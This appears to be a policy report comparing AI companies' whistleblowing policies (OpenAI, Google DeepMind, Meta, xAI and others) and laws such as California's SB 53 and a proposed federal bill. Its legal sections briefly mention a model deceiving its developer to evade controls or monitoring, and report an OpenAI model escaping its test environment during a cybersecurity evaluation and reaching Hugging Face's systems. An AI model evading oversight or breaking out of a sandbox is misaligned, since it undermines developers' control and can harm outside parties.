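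The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. They then discuss the findings with people such as human resources staff and report to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". This is ordinary for many workplace complaints, since managers usually decide on discipline. It is less reassuring if the complaint is about a senior executive, because the policy does not specify who the appropriate manager would be.

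The reporter should receive an update within 30 days of the initial report, unless there are extenuating circumstances. This limit is stricter than the European one. OpenAI also tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter, but how much they learn about the outcome depends on privacy and on OpenAI's legal obligations.

Between 30 and 45 days after an investigation closes, OpenAI may contact the reporter to ask whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. This later check is useful because retaliation often takes time to appear, for example in a poor performance review or a lost project. OpenAI offers it for "certain types of concerns", naming retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. The policy does not guarantee the same check for someone who reported a deliberate breach of a safety policy, though they could reasonably want one.

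OpenAI's definition of retaliation is fairly broad, covering attempts to dismiss or demote someone as well as subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating them. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management". An employer needs some exception like this, because reporting a concern should not protect a person from criticism of unrelated work. However, many retaliation disputes are about whether a decision was performance management or punishment.

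The protection also depends on good faith, which the 2026 policy defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention. Knowingly making a false report is bad faith. It is less clear whether the policy protects someone who honestly believes something on poor evidence.

### How OpenAI handles an AI safety concern

OpenAI wants staff to raise most safety concerns during normal work, such as in research meetings, launch reviews and policy discussions. Its reason is that these concerns are often "high context", meaning that evaluating them takes detailed knowledge of the model and the product. This is a sensible default. A researcher who doubts a test result will usually get a better and faster answer from the person who ran the test than from a compliance officer.

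Normal channels can also fail. Employees warned in emails that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing, and the company ignored them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). No deadline applies to such an email, and Compliance may never hear about it unless the sender or a manager escalates it, though the policy does require managers to escalate issues promptly.

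Staff can escalate a safety concern at any time by going to Compliance or using the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. They don't have to show that they have tried everything else. OpenAI asks people who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong."

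Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject to establish whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, Compliance may conclude that the concern is about a business or policy decision that already involved the appropriate people. Otherwise it may take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. The Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on what new models can do and makes recommendations before release, according to a company statement that Warren and Trahan cite. The Safety and Security Committee is a board committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024.

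OpenAI says that this process is not a formal investigation. Suppose an engineer believes that a new model's safeguards against helping someone make a biological weapon are too weak. If the Safety Advisory Group never saw the worst test results, the process could work well, because Compliance can discover the omission and send the results to the group. But if the group saw the results and recommended the launch anyway, Compliance could find that the right people decided with the right information. The engineer's claim that they decided badly would then go no further unless Compliance chose to take it to the board.

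There is a case for limiting Compliance in this way, since its staff are unlikely to know whether a biological safeguard is adequate, and a formal inquiry into every technical disagreement could make colleagues wary of debating openly. But the limit also preserves the "business or policy decision" category from 2024. OpenAI used that category then to decide where to send a concern, and Compliance can now use it to close one after a review. The review is still an improvement, because someone outside the launch team at least has to ask who made the decision and what they knew.

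Unlike the misconduct procedure, the safety procedure has no deadline for acknowledgement, no 30-day update, no stated check for conflicts of interest and no later contact about retaliation. If someone reports anonymously, Compliance will tell them when the review has finished, but there is no deadline for finishing it. A concern about a launch the following week could still be under review when the model is released. Conflicts of interest are also possible, because a complaint about the Safety Advisory Group's advice could go back to that group.

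### Anonymity and confidentiality

OpenAI says it cannot use metadata to identify people who report anonymously through the Integrity Line. Investigators may ask for more information or invite the reporter to a meeting, and the reporter can decline. Names and other details in any report go only to people who need to know them.

The 2026 text does not repeat the explicit 2024 ban on trying to identify anonymous reporters. It commits OpenAI to respecting requests for anonymity, and a manager who tried to identify a reporter might still break the rules on retaliation. But the 2024 ban was clearer because it prohibited the attempt itself, so an employee could complain before suffering any harm.

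### Reporting outside OpenAI

Staff may report to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy protects those who do so in good faith. The 2024 version listed regulators and enforcement agencies. The new version adds Congress and other legislative bodies, and lists the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting breaches of the state's frontier AI law or potentially catastrophic safety issues.

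These terms address the main allegation in the SEC complaint, that staff needed the company's consent. They also help people who are concerned about something that breaks no rule. A researcher worried about a dangerous but lawful release might struggle to find an agency with a relevant rule to enforce, but a congressional committee can still take an interest.

The right to raise concerns does not extend to telling the public. When OpenAI announced the policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it said current and former staff still may not do except in legally protected disclosures, because the technology is important to US national security. A former employee may now criticise OpenAI without risking their equity, but could still face legal action for publishing internal documents that support the criticism.

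### Different terms in different countries

The policy ends with an appendix of extra terms for the European Union, India, Ireland, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The EU terms, which make the biggest difference, apply in member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. They extend protection to former employees, job applicants, suppliers and shareholders, among others. OpenAI must get a person's explicit consent before revealing their identity beyond authorised staff, unless the law requires disclosure. People who report concerns can ask to meet Compliance in person. They may also be protected if they go public, provided they meet the EU directive's conditions.

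The terms for Ireland expand the list of reportable wrongdoing to include attempts to conceal a danger to health, safety or the environment. The terms for India cover sexual harassment complaints, which go to an internal committee under national law. The appendix also warns that OpenAI may need to confirm a reporter's identity in South Korean harassment cases, and that the Emirati authorities may require it to reveal a reporter's identity in an official investigation.

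An engineer in Dublin could therefore have a right to refuse to let OpenAI share their name, while a colleague in San Francisco who made the same report would have only a general promise that OpenAI will limit the information to people who need it. OpenAI is free to apply the European consent rule everywhere, which would make the policy simpler.

### AIWI's assessment

AIWI assessed the 2024 policy in detail before the new one appeared. It applied the EU directive and Terracol's principles, and checked the text against information on internal practices in the AI Safety Index, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's rating of AI companies. Outside reviewers included a San Francisco employment lawyer and a former Apple employee who had faced retaliation. Two reviewers came from Whistleblower-Netzwerk, the German organisation that hosts AIWI.

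AIWI discussed its 13 recommendations with OpenAI's leadership. When the new policy came out, AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier AI company's. OpenAI told AIWI that it had already been revising the policy when the feedback arrived, so it is unclear how many of the changes resulted from AIWI's feedback.

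The count is generous because it includes partial as well as significant progress. AIWI describes two of the three critical improvements as only partial. These are the larger role for Compliance, which reduces the legal team's involvement, and the separate category for AI safety concerns. The third improvement is the deadlines and follow-up checks, which AIWI praises for ending the silence that reporters could face under the old policy. But OpenAI sets those deadlines only in the misconduct procedure, so they do little for someone who raises a safety concern.

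AIWI's remaining objections mostly concern disputes between OpenAI and the person who reported a concern. The policy does not establish that employees can enforce the ban on retaliation beyond their existing legal rights, and it includes no warning that the promise may be voluntary. OpenAI also does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege, which lets a company withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers from a court. An employee suing over retaliation might then be unable to get records of how OpenAI handled their report.

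AIWI also could not tell from the policy how independent Compliance is of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. This matters most in the safety procedure, where Compliance controls whether a concern reaches the board. A reporter who disagrees with the result cannot appeal and has no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.

AIWI also found no commitment to monitor how well the system works or to report regularly on its use to the board, staff or public. Without usage figures, an employee can't tell whether Compliance has ever sent a safety concern to the board committee. AIWI noted that the policy also omits some duties under California law. It concluded that well-informed insiders might avoid the channel unless OpenAI resolves these questions, especially if their report involves senior leaders or a catastrophic risk.

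AIWI assessed only the written policy and acknowledged that OpenAI might follow good practices it had not written down. It promised a full evaluation that would ask OpenAI about them. In June 2026, AIWI's case study on Kokotajlo still relied on the preliminary assessment, and in July OpenAI's website still carried the January policy.

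## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and others: what is known of their policies

Most other frontier developers have some policy for raising concerns but keep it private. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rated nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, and only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full policy. The other seven were Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the French developer Mistral and three Chinese developers, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. Outsiders know about these seven companies' policies mainly from their codes of conduct, safety frameworks and answers to the Institute's survey.

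### The survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey includes 16 mostly multiple-choice questions on whistleblowing. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) answered the version published in July 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in the next round, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). In 2026, five of nine companies answered, according to *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026). Meta was among them, but xAI had dropped out, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Z.ai returned the survey all three times but skipped the whistleblowing questions each time.

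The table combines the survey answers with the companies' public documents.

| Developer | Full policy public? | Anonymous reports? | People protected | AI safety concerns named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | No, only a code of conduct | Yes, by its own answer | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners, suppliers, people who help a reporter | Yes, by its own answer |
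| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | Planned for reports about AI risk | Same groups as Google | Yes, by its own answer |
| xAI | No | Yes, by its late 2025 answer | Current employees, by its July 2025 answer | Only breaches of law, by its late 2025 answer |
| Mistral | No | Yes, for "users" | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, only a code of ethics | Unknown | Employees | No |
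| Z.ai | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Companies wrote these answers about themselves, and outsiders cannot check them when the policy is private. They can check OpenAI's answers because its policy is public. The survey asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, accredited journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI chose the broadest option, "full" protection, in late 2025 and added a note that its policy protects disclosures to government agencies. The policy OpenAI had published at the time offered no similar protection for talking to a journalist, so its answer claimed more protection than the policy gave.

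The answers still have some value because they are public statements that staff or regulators can later cite against the company, and outsiders can ask about changes between surveys. But the answers don't show a policy's exceptions or whether anyone at the company uses it.

### Google DeepMind

Google told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that its whistleblowing policy was public, and linked to its code of conduct. It said it also had "several internal policies that cover whistleblowing", which it has not published. The code lists ways to raise concerns, bans retaliation and applies to contractors as well as employees. The Future of Life Institute did not count the code as a public whistleblowing policy.

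According to Google's answers, its internal policies cover breaches of the law and of the company's safety framework, pressure to lower safety standards, and misleading statements to outsiders about what a model can do. They also cover credible safety concerns even when no rule has been broken. Staff can report to a board member, an ethics officer, the legal department or human resources, among others. Former employees and contractors have fewer channels than current staff.

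Google said on a form that it accepts anonymous reports and protects the reporter's identity with specific technical measures, such as an encrypted system. It did not choose the option that also promised confidentiality to people who give their names. That could be an oversight, since the form allowed only one answer, but confidentiality matters to anyone who reports openly to a manager or a lawyer.

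Google chose the strictest available answer on deadlines, which was that it would acknowledge a report within seven days, give updates within 30 and reach an outcome within 90. If it missed a deadline, the reporter could go to senior leaders or to a regulator. That answer is hard to reconcile with the Future of Life Institute's 2026 scoring of companies' policies, which gave Google no points for acknowledging reports within seven days. OpenAI's published policy has no deadline for an outcome.

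Google ranked among the bottom three in an evaluation, cited by AIWI, of the reporting systems of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands. AIWI also notes that an investor, Trillium Asset Management, has called on Google to have its whistleblowing policies reviewed. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluation or the more favourable survey is more accurate without seeing the internal policies. In 2026 Google told the Institute that nothing had changed since the previous survey.

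An AI engineer of Palestinian heritage has told a British employment tribunal that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel, the Future of Life Institute reports. Google disputes his account and denies dismissing him for expressing opinions. Even a broad policy like Google's may not protect someone who objects to a lawful contract, because the objection might not count as a safety concern under the categories Google listed in the survey.

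### Meta

Meta told the Future of Life Institute in a 2026 survey response that it has a private Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. Asked why the policy was private, Meta replied that it is available to all personnel and summarised in the code of conduct, but did not explain why outsiders can't read the full text. Meta publishes its full harassment policy, including the channels for complaints, so it evidently has no general objection to publishing internal procedures.

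A policy available only to staff may also be less useful than a public one, which an employee can read at home without anyone at the company knowing. In an anonymous survey by AIWI, one AI company insider said they felt uncomfortable asking about whistleblowing procedures. Another said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the subject.

Meta gave the Institute a list of reportable concerns as broad as Google's. It said that the people handling reports can open investigations, including into senior managers, without management's approval and can bring in outside experts. It did not answer the question about deadlines.

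Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, employees will also have a separate procedure for anonymously reporting breaches of the framework and "any specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Meta plans to give them regular updates. The company described this procedure as still under development, but said in its survey answer that its existing policy already covers breaches of the framework. Both statements could be true if the new procedure only adds detail.

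Meta's planned procedure has two weaknesses. First, all reports will ultimately go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer and the Director also assign each model's risk level and decide whether to approve its release. Second, Meta's framework does not mention an alternative recipient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a similar dual role, but Anthropic lets staff choose another recipient.

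The other weakness is that Meta's promise of protection explicitly covers only employees who report non-compliance in good faith or refuse to do something unlawful. It does not mention people who report a danger that breaks no rule, even though the new procedure will accept their reports. The private policy may cover them, and Meta could easily correct the omission before the procedure takes effect.

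Meta's treatment of a former employee may also discourage reports. Sarah Wynn-Williams, once Facebook's director of global public policy, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later published a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Institute concluded that Meta's enforcement of the agreement undermines a policy that looks reasonable as written.

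Senator Grassley (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg and three other Meta executives in July, following up a letter he had sent in April 2025 about reported efforts to silence Wynn-Williams. In the earlier letter he had asked, as he had asked OpenAI, how many times staff had requested to disclose information to federal authorities. A safety researcher leaving Meta would have reason to read any exit agreement carefully, although Wynn-Williams's case did not begin with an AI safety report.

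### xAI

Between July 2025 and June 2026, xAI publicly described its arrangements for raising concerns four times, in two sets of survey answers and two safety frameworks, and the descriptions are inconsistent. In July 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that it kept its policy private because it "only applies to xAI employees". Most staff policies, including those that other companies publish, also apply only to the company's own employees.

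The policy xAI described then was weak. It did not provide for anonymous reports, and human resources could not investigate without management's approval. Staff could report to human resources or directly to an authority. The policy covered safety concerns even when no rule had been broken, but not breaches of xAI's own safety framework.

By late 2025, xAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute had improved in some ways. The company now accepted anonymous reports, though its policy specified no technical measures to protect the sender. Investigators no longer needed management's approval, and staff could also report to a manager or the legal department. But xAI now listed only breaches of law as reportable. On these answers, an engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful release could have reported the concern in July but not by the winter. The policy may have changed, or a different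 person may have filled in the form, and only the policy's text would show which.

In its safety framework of 30 December, xAI (2025) allowed employees to report breaches of the framework anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. It also stated that staff had whistleblower protections for telling government agencies about imminent threats to public safety.

xAI (2026) replaced that framework on 30 June and dropped both statements. The new text mentions "employee escalation" as one way the company may learn of an incident, but does not describe how it works or protect the employee. It also mentions anonymous reporting channels, in a list of ways to monitor models after release. Since the same list includes feedback from end users, these channels may be meant for customers.

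xAI may have kept its anonymous channel after removing the statements, but staff lost a public promise they could have cited. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists xAI and Google among the developers subject to Californian and European rules that include whistleblower protections, and a company cannot end a legal duty by editing its framework.

### Microsoft and Amazon

The Institute's index of nine companies did not include Microsoft or Amazon, so neither has comparable survey answers. In its safety framework, Microsoft directs staff with concerns to its existing reporting channels, where they can choose to remain anonymous. This is practical because an established system already has investigators and procedures, though the investigators would need technical help with a report about a model.

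The Future of Life Institute names Microsoft, alongside Volkswagen and Siemens, as highly transparent about its internal whistleblowing system and as publishing annual statistics. No frontier developer in the index does this. But readers would learn little about AI safety from company-wide figures for a business as large as Microsoft unless it counted AI safety reports separately.

Microsoft's framework is also "subject to Microsoft's broader corporate governance procedures, including independent internal audit". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of 12 companies and gave Microsoft the highest score for internal audit. They could not tell whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedure. An employee who reports that a safeguard doesn't work would need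 the auditors to examine the risks.

Amazon's framework requires the team that tests its models to report any result above a critical threshold to the senior vice president in charge of model development, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. A worrying result should therefore reach senior leaders without anyone having to become a whistleblower. The rule does not help an engineer who thinks the test was too easy to pass, or who works on another team and disagrees with how leaders responded.

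A few other companies address staff concerns in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues gave G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, the same high score as Anthropic for encouraging staff to speak up, partly because it has defined channels for reporting security incidents. The scores measure whether a company has made a written commitment, not how well it keeps it. The chipmaker Nvidia interviews its engineering teams to find early signs of risk. Engineers might mention worries in an interview that they would never put in a formal report, but they might not be willing to criticise a manager's decision there.

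### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral has disclosed very little. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company says it has "a formalized whistleblower policy" and an anonymous channel through which "users" can report potential issues or fraud. It is unclear whether "users" includes Mistral's own staff. The EU directive requires Mistral to give its staff an internal channel, but only for breaches of EU law.

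The Institute found no public policy at Z.ai or DeepSeek. Z.ai refused to answer the survey's whistleblowing questions, but this does not show that it lacks a policy, because the survey had a separate option for companies without one. DeepSeek did not respond to the survey. The Institute also found no public reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at either company. Staff may have had little to report, or they may have no safe way to report concerns.

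Alibaba Cloud has disclosed slightly more. Under Alibaba's code of ethics, employees should report breaches of the law, the code or company policies to a compliance officer, and the company promises not to retaliate. The code does not mention AI safety.

Alibaba's record gives staff some reason to doubt that promise. In August 2021, after complaining internally, an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. The company dismissed the manager, then dismissed the employee that November, accusing her of spreading false information and damaging its reputation. It also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case inside the company.

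## California's requirement of an anonymous channel, and the laws around it

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to let some of their staff report serious dangers anonymously. The requirement is part of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

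The act also requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An engineer who reports that a company skipped a test the framework requires may therefore be describing a violation of state law, rather than just a broken promise, as before the act. This applies only to the framework a company publishes to meet the act, which at Anthropic is the Frontier Compliance Framework, not the Responsible Scaling Policy.

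### Which companies and which staff

The act applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started training, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. All frontier developers must obey the ban on retaliation, but only large ones must provide an anonymous channel. A well-funded start-up with few customers could therefore train a frontier model without having to provide an anonymous channel.

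The main protections cover only a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), causing death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
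- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The act would clearly cover a researcher who tests whether models can help build biological weapons, and probably a security engineer who guards the weights. It is less clear whether it covers a product engineer who comes across an alarming test result while preparing a launch. The definition does not cover contractors, outside evaluators or non-employee directors, and it does not mention former employees.

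Each company has to judge for itself which employees are covered, because it must notify them of their rights. A cautious company could avoid making that judgment by notifying everyone, though a notice would not by itself make more people covered employees.

### What a covered employee can report

The act protects disclosures that the developer has violated it, for example by ignoring its own published framework or making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. It also protects disclosures that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a rule.

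The threshold for catastrophic risk is high. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

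The Legislature also excluded risks from information already publicly available in similar form and from lawful federal government activity. For whistleblowers, however, the definition covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

Many serious harms would not meet this definition. If a chatbot encouraged vulnerable teenagers to hurt themselves, the harm would occur in many separate conversations and probably involve none of the three listed behaviours. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said that the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee,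 which she denies. A child-safety concern would be unlikely to qualify as a catastrophic risk under California's law.

The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation, but does not lose protection by making an honest and reasonable mistake. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or the general public. The act doesn't define "federal authority", which leaves some doubt about whether a member of Congress counts.

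### The anonymous channel and the company's other duties

A large developer must provide "a reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosures by covered employees. It must give the reporter monthly updates on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. To update a reporter whose name it does not know, the company needs a two-way system, such as a third-party hotline.

At least once a quarter, the company must also share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. This wording suggests that the board should see the substance of each report, not just a count. If a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, the company does not have to share it with that person, though the exception does not expressly forbid doing so. The exception also does not address reports about the person running the investigation.

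All frontier developers must also notify covered employees of their rights. They can do this by keeping a notice posted in the workplace and giving equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or by sending everyone a written notice each year and making sure they acknowledge it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticised the act but welcomed its provisions for a secure internal channel and for reminding staff of their rights.

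OpenAI's published Raising Concerns Policy, as revised in January 2026, includes an anonymous hotline but does not state several of the other duties.

| Duty under SB 53 | OpenAI's published policy |
|---|---|
| Anonymous internal channel | Yes, the Integrity Line |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | For misconduct, an update within 30 days and notice when the matter is resolved. For AI safety concerns, no schedule |
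| Quarterly sharing with officers and directors | No schedule. The board's Audit Committee may hear of serious misconduct allegations |
| Exception for accused officers and directors | A conflict-of-interest check for misconduct reports, none stated for safety concerns |

OpenAI may still meet these duties in practice. The act does not require a company to publish its reporting procedure, and OpenAI could send monthly updates or brief its directors under internal instructions. But an employee could not learn from the public policy alone that they are entitled to monthly updates.

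An employee can use the anonymous channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore be entitled to use the channel and still lack protection if the company identified and punished them.

The second gap is that the ban on retaliation covers internal disclosures only if they are made to a person with authority over the reporter or to another covered employee. A compliance officer who runs the hotline may be neither, so a company could argue that a report to that officer is unprotected. A court might well reject this argument, since the Legislature directed that the act be "liberally construed to effectuate its purposes".

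### Enforcement

An employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees because companies control most of the evidence about why they dismissed someone.

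Employees can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, for example to stop a dismissal. The judge must consider whether the alleged retaliation would discourage colleagues from using their rights, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win can recover reasonable legal fees. The ban also covers contracts, so a company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to prevent a covered employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General.

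Only the Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. They apply when a large developer fails to publish required documents, makes prohibited misleading statements, fails to report an incident or does not comply with its own framework. They do not apply to failing to provide an anonymous channel. An employee might be able to sue over a missing channel under the labour provisions, but would have to do so as a named plaintiff.

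From January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. These figures may be the first official indication available to outsiders of how often AI staff report concerns to the state. They won't show how many people used only their company's own channel. The individual employee reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Attorney General may share them with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

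### How the protections became narrower

Earlier versions of the bill protected more people. An analysis published by the California Legislature describes one that covered employees and contractors of large developers. Early drafts also included board members and corporate officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation that compared the versions. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, legislators limited the protections to employees in critical safety roles.

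It is unclear who asked for the change. A spokesman for Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, attributed the late amendments to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. His office would not say who was responsible for individual edits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters and several technology trade groups among its opponents, but cautioned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

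The narrower definition disappointed several early supporters. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, argued that it threatened transparency in an industry that already had little regulation. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Newsom's own expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees. It also pointed out that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover safety hazards even when no law has been broken.

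Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope. He argued that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the protections unfairly, and that companies had legitimate concerns about trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. The concern about unfair use has some merit, because even an unfounded report takes time to investigate. The trade-secret argument is weaker, because a contractor who warned the Attorney General would not be publishing anything. The act does not protect disclosures to the press, it keeps employees' reports out of public records, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing reports on.

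Under the act, a covered employee can warn of a catastrophic danger before anyone is hurt, as Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press. The outlet went too far in concluding that the act protects most reports only after someone has suffered harm. It reasoned that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, but the list of incidents determines which employees the act covers. The rules on what those employees can report refer to dangers and violations.

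Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy made a more lasting objection, that whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The act requires reasonable cause rather than proof, but an employee still has to judge whether the harm could exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. A researcher who finds a weak safeguard may have strong evidence of the weakness but very little evidence of how much harm it could lead to.

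SB 53's narrow definition of an employee matters less for reports of violations, because an older state law also covers them. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code bans retaliation against employees who disclose suspected violations of law to certain recipients, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explains. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees outside its definition, including when they report breaches of SB 53 itself. A product engineer who reports that a company broke its published framework might therefore rely on the older law. If the engineer warns of a danger that breaks no rule, neither law clearly protects them.

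### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The state relies on existing law to protect whistleblowers. That law covers employees who reasonably believe that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no casualty or damage thresholds like California's, and it covers employees outside safety roles. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as an exception, since most states protect only reports of legal violations.

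New York has broader protection against retaliation but does not appear to require a reporting channel like California's. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a mid-2026 comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists California's act and Illinois's SB 315 as requiring both notice to staff and an internal process for anonymous reports. At the time, the Illinois bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's signature. An engineer in New York might therefore have better protection against retaliation than a colleague in California but no legal right to an anonymous channel or monthly updates.

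From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. That duty is broad, so an engineer in Dublin who thinks the safeguards against biological misuse are inadequate may be able to report a suspected breach of it. The directive also protects contractors, whom California's act leaves out, but it does not itself require an anonymous channel, as California's act does.

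### The federal bill

No federal law was written specifically for whistleblowers at AI companies. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would change that. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and the House has a companion version.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors in any role. It has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would cover small AI companies as well as frontier developers. Staff could report violations of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, or a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a suitable person inside the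 company. The bill would protect people who report only internally, unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, under which Paul Somers lost his case.

Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not decided the case within 180 days. If they won, they would be entitled to reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An employer could not use a contract to waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration first. But the bill would not require companies to provide an anonymous channel, so it would add to California's law without replacing that law's main requirement.

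Sayidali and colleagues test the current protections against a real incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, SB 53's rule on dangers would protect them only if they worked in a covered role and had reasonable grounds to expect catastrophic harm. Under the federal bill, anyone on the staff could qualify for protection if they reasonably believed that the danger was substantial and specific and that OpenAI had not responded appropriately.

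Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* but want to remove the condition about the company's response. They argue that this condition would make whistleblowers prove both the danger and the inadequate response, and let an employer defend itself by pointing to any measure it had taken, however superficial. The first point is somewhat overstated, since the bill also protects people who reasonably believe that a failure occurred. The second is stronger, because a company could argue that a meeting or a minor fix made the employee's belief unreasonable, and courts would have no established definition of an appropriate response to apply.

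Their other proposals include protecting reports of state AI law violations. The bill as drafted covers only federal law, so a breach of SB 53 would not count as a violation. They would also protect staff who refuse an order they reasonably believe is unlawful, and outside evaluators, who may see a developer misreport a test but are not employed by it. For retaliation, they propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue and a presumption that any adverse action within 90 days of a report was punishment for it. They would explicitly protect equity and immigration status, which an employer could use to pressure someone.

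The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had already made a protected report, but it might not reassure someone who is still deciding whether to speak. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, which found that broad agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. They want Congress to copy the SEC rule behind the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. The rule lets the agency penalise a company for imposing such an agreement, and one case under it led to an $18 million penalty.

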